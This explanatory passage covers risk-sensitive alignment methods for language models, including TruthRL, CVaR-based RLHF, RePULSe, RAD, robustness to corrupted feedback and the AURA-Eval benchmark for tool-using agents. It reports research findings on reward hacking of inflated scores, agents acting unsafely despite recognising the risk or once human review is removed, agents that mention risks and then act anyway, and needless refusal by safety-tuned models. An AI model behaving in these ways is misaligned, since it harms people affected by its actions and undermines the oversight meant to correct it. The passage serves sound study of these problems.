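A checker can also return more than two results. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer factual questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention such as "I don't know", and −1 for a false answer. These rewards match the returns at the ravine for a success, a time-out and a fall, when a fall scores −1. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

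The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, the question set used for training, when the model could consult retrieved documents.

| Training reward | Correct | Abstained | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Two levels | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Three levels | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

The three-level reward halved false answers but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. If the two-level model had abstained at random as often as the three-level model did, it would have given about 46% correct and 30% false answers, so the three-level model abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong. Across four question sets, accuracy fell further, from 52.2% to 44.4%, while false answers fell from 47.7% to 18.8%.

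Under the three-level reward, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Changing the reward for abstaining moves this threshold, and Wei and colleagues tested two alternatives.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Abstained | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
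| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

They conclude that 0 gives the best balance. But their main score, the share of correct answers minus the share of false ones, is the same as the three-level training reward. The model in the last row is better if a false answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

GRPO, the algorithm used here, largely cancels the effect of giving false answers a much lower score to make the model more careful. It samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a group contains only correct and false answers, the resulting weights are the same whether a false answer scores −1 or −999. In a group of eight with six correct answers, one abstention and one false answer, the weights are as follows.

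| Score for a false answer | Correct | Abstention | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.54 | −0.90 | −2.33 |
| −9 | 0.42 | 0.11 | −2.63 |
| −999 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

The penalty for the false answer hardly grows, but the difference between a correct answer and an abstention disappears. A very large severity weight therefore adds little protection and gives the model less reason to answer. Skipping the division by the standard deviation would preserve the weight but bring back the noise from rare, large penalties.

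### Risk-averse RLHF

A reward model's graded score gives a tail criterion more information than a pass-or-fail checker does. Safe RLHF limits the average harmfulness of responses, so many harmless responses can offset a few terrible ones. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) later introduced risk-averse RLHF (RA-RLHF), which optimises CVaR instead. It ranks the sampled responses by reward and updates the model on the lowest. Chaudhary and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J in three text-generation tasks, including ones built from film reviews and toxic online comments.

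RA-RLHF needs a separate training run for each risk level. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model for a range of levels, much as RC-DSAC does for a wheeled robot. Part of the network has several sets of parameters, and a small gating network mixes them according to α. Another network predicts the threshold η in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for each prompt and risk level. Both learn together, so responses above the threshold also enter the update, but they all get the same credit, however good they are.

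Liu and colleagues used models ranging in size from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report that the single model performed about as well as models trained for one risk level each and could also be set to risk levels between those seen in training. Feeding α into the parameters controlled the model more reliably than stating it in the prompt.

In this objective, Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to the reward after the KL penalty. As a result, the risk level does not change the best policy for a model that can give each prompt any distribution of responses.

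The standard RLHF optimum gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/k). Substituting this into the penalised reward gives k log Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every response to a prompt therefore has the same penalised reward, so CVaR equals the mean. No other policy has a higher mean, and CVaR cannot exceed the mean, so this policy maximises CVaR at every α.

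For example, suppose the original model gives a good response with a reward of 1 in 98% of cases and a bad one with a reward of −1 in the other 2%. With k = 1, standard RLHF lowers the chance of the bad response to 0.28%. Because the bad response is now much rarer than under the original model, the KL term adds 1.98 to its reward, raising it to 0.98. The good response's reward also becomes 0.98 after the KL term, so there is no lower tail for CVaR to act on.

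Any difference between risk levels must then come from the limits of the network or its training, which are real, especially for a model with 70 million parameters. A designer who wants α to change the target can instead apply CVaR to the reward alone and subtract the KL penalty separately. In the example, standard training divides the odds of a bad response by e², or about 7. CVaR at α = 0.05 with a separate penalty would divide them by e⁴⁰.

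### Learning to sample bad outputs

Even with the right objective, a model can learn directly only from bad responses that it produces. A failure rate of one in a million still means a thousand failures in a billion queries, yet ordinary training would almost never sample one. Zhao and colleagues address this with RePULSe, which trains a second language model to produce the first one's bad outputs. The sampler aims at the distribution

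σ(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) × exp(−βr(x, y)),

which favours responses that have low rewards but that the main model might still plausibly give. If 2% of responses score −1 and the rest score 1, setting β to 2 raises the share of bad responses from 2% to 53%. Importance weights correct for the sampler's imperfect match to this target. Each update raises the mean reward as usual and also lowers the probability of the sampled bad responses, with a weight λ.

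The gradient of log E[exp(−βr)] is the average of ∇ log π over σ, so the second part of the update, which lowers the probability of samples from σ, raises the exponential criterion. With exact sampling, RePULSe therefore maximises the mean plus λβ times the exponential criterion for each prompt, and its novelty is its method for finding the tail.

In a small test, Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2 to complete one prompt with at most two tokens, which let them calculate exactly the total probability of a list of offensive words. Standard methods lowered that probability quickly and then made little progress. RePULSe kept lowering it and reached a much lower level with almost the same average reward.

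Two larger tests used 20,000 training prompts, some written to provoke bad responses. SmolLM-135M-Instruct generated up to 20 tokens per response and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct up to 100. The researchers gave every method the same total number of samples. Because RePULSe needs two sets of samples per update, it made half as many updates to the main model. It still offered a better trade-off between average return and the rate of bad outputs, most clearly where that rate was low. It also seemed to resist an automated attack that adds a misleading suffix to the prompt, though that test used only ten prompts.

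The advantage depends on training the model nearly to completion. With a weaker KL penalty, which makes training take longer, RePULSe fell far behind standard methods that made twice as many passes through the prompts. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the sampler is itself a model trained to be harmful, so a capable one could do damage if it leaked.

### Comparing whole distributions of cost

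Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), from *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), uses separate models for helpfulness and harm, as Safe RLHF does, but replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison between the new model and a reference model. The aim is first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that the new model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at any quantile. Every spectral criterion is a weighted average of quantiles, so a model that achieves this is at least as safe as the reference model by all of them, and the designer doesn't have to choose α.

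Dominance is hard to enforce directly. RAD samples responses from both models, sorts their costs and requires

∫ (Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q))+ dq ≥ κ,

where Q(q) is the cost at quantile q and κ is a chosen margin. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the requirement, and a smoothed version of the comparison supplies a gradient.

The formula adds up the cost gaps at quantiles where the new model is better but omits those where it is worse. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 1, while the new model's responses have a cost of 0 in 98% of cases and 10 in the other 2%. The integral is 0.98, close to the highest value possible here, even though the worst 2% of responses now have ten times the cost. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a positive value does not certify dominance. Requiring the opposite gaps, (Q_new − Q_ref)+, to add up to zero would certify it.

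RAD also lets the designer weight quantiles differently. If the designer put all the weight on the worst 2%, the new model in this example would score zero and fail. The designer would then be choosing a risk level again, as with CVaR.

Chittepu and colleagues trained on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. They report that their model's responses were less harmful than those of a model trained with Safe RLHF, with competitive helpfulness, and that it also did better on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training.

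### When the learned reward is wrong

These methods identify bad responses by their learned scores, but a low score does not necessarily mean serious harm. When Zhao and colleagues read their models' outputs, they found that nonsense and irrelevant text also received low rewards. They therefore counted an output as bad only if its reward fell below a strict threshold, and they acknowledge that this misses some harmful outputs. A high score for a harmful response is a worse error. If labellers like confident but dangerous medical advice, it gets a high score and stays outside the tail, so CVaR training never corrects it.

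Reward errors in the tail affect CVaR more than the mean. If a reward model mistakes half of all falls from the ledge for successes, the estimated mean rises by 0.02, from 0.96 to 0.98. The estimated CVaR at α = 0.05 rises by 0.40, from 0.20 to 0.60, which is 20 times as much.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyse this amplification for an agent that gets one comparison per episode. An adversary sees the true answer to each comparison and can reverse up to C answers in K episodes. If the environment's transition probabilities are known, the regret of their algorithm grows at most in proportion to

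(d/κ) × √(K/α) + dC/(κα),

apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here d is the number of features in the reward, and κ measures how clearly the comparisons reflect differences in reward. Going from α = 1 to α = 0.05 multiplies the first term, the ordinary cost of learning, by about 4.5. It multiplies the second, the cost of false labels, by 20. More data shrinks the first term's share of each episode but does not help with the second if a fixed proportion of labels is wrong.

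The proposed remedy gives less weight to comparisons of unfamiliar behaviour, where a single false label could change the reward estimate most. The algorithm sets the weight before it sees the label, so an adversary cannot influence the weight through that label. In simulations with four kinds of attack, the weighted method consistently had lower regret than the same method without weights. The theory assumes that the reward is linear in known features, which is far from true of a language model's reward. The remedy also has a drawback for safety, because rare dangerous behaviour is likely to be unfamiliar, so correct warnings about it would lose weight too.

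Errors at the top of the reward scale cause a different problem, which CVaR may help with. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that occasionally give enormous scores to worthless outputs. Suppose one such output scores 10,000 and the original model produces it with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰. A new model that produces it once in 1,000 responses gains 10 points on average, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.09, so the KL penalty is a weak defence. Zhang and colleagues propose Rényi divergence, which penalises such large changes in probability more heavily. In their experiments, it kept the learned reward closer to true quality.

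An output this rare would not raise CVaR at α = 0.05, because its score is far above the worst 5%. The model would have to produce it in more than 95% of responses before it affected the tail average, and the KL divergence would then be about 95. CVaR therefore makes rare, inflated scores harder to exploit, but it is more sensitive to mistakes about which responses are worst.

### Agents that use tools

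When a language model can run commands, send messages or make purchases, chance events outside the model affect the outcome, as they do when the robot slips. An agent can therefore do something dangerous without causing harm. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) object in *AURA-Eval* that a final label of safe or unsafe doesn't show whether the agent noticed the risk.

Shang and colleagues' test stops a recorded task at a critical moment and prompts the model for its next thought and action. In one scenario, a user wants a computer to shut down at midnight while a video editor is running on it. A variant replaces the editor with an intensive-care monitor. Three language models then separately judge how far the agent recognised the risk in its reasoning, what kind of action it took, and whether that action was safe. The researchers turned 157 recorded tasks into 1,249 test items and ran 20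 models on them.

Some items have a safe path, meaning the agent can do what the user asked without causing the harm. In the others, carrying out the request would cause the harm, so the agent has to ask, warn, refuse or suggest something else.

| Models | Unsafe actions, safe path available | Unsafe actions, no safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| General open-weight | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

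The frontier group included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both of which now have successors. All 20 models acted unsafely more often when there was no safe path.

Comparing tasks that have a safe path with tasks that don't also reveals needless caution. Models tuned for safety refused tasks with a safe path more often than other open-weight models did. Frontier models rarely refused these tasks, and when there was no safe path, they most often proposed an alternative. A low refusal rate is not enough by itself, since Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3 32B seldom refused but often carried out the harmful requests.

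Models usually behaved more safely when they recognised a risk, but not always. In scenarios with no safe path, about half of Llama-3.1-8B's actions were unsafe even when its reasoning described the likely harm. Safe behaviour could also depend on a single safeguard. When Shang and colleagues changed some scenarios so that nobody could review the action before it took effect, 45 of 86 previously safe responses became unsafe.

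Shang and colleagues only evaluate agents, and none of the training methods above uses near misses by tool-using agents. Labels like theirs could identify these near misses for training. If the agent schedules the shutdown without noticing the monitor and a nurse cancels it in time, the outcome is safe but the action is labeled unsafe. A designer could give that episode a lower return than one in which the agent asked first.

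The action label is a better basis for such a penalty than the reasoning label, because an agent rewarded for mentioning risks could learn to mention them and then act anyway. But the action labels are also imperfect, since a panel of five language models agreed with human annotators on 66 of 84 safety labels in a validation sample. At that error rate, mislabelled episodes could easily outnumber real near misses in the worst 5%, so a designer would do better to start with a modest penalty in the mean return than with CVaR at a small α.
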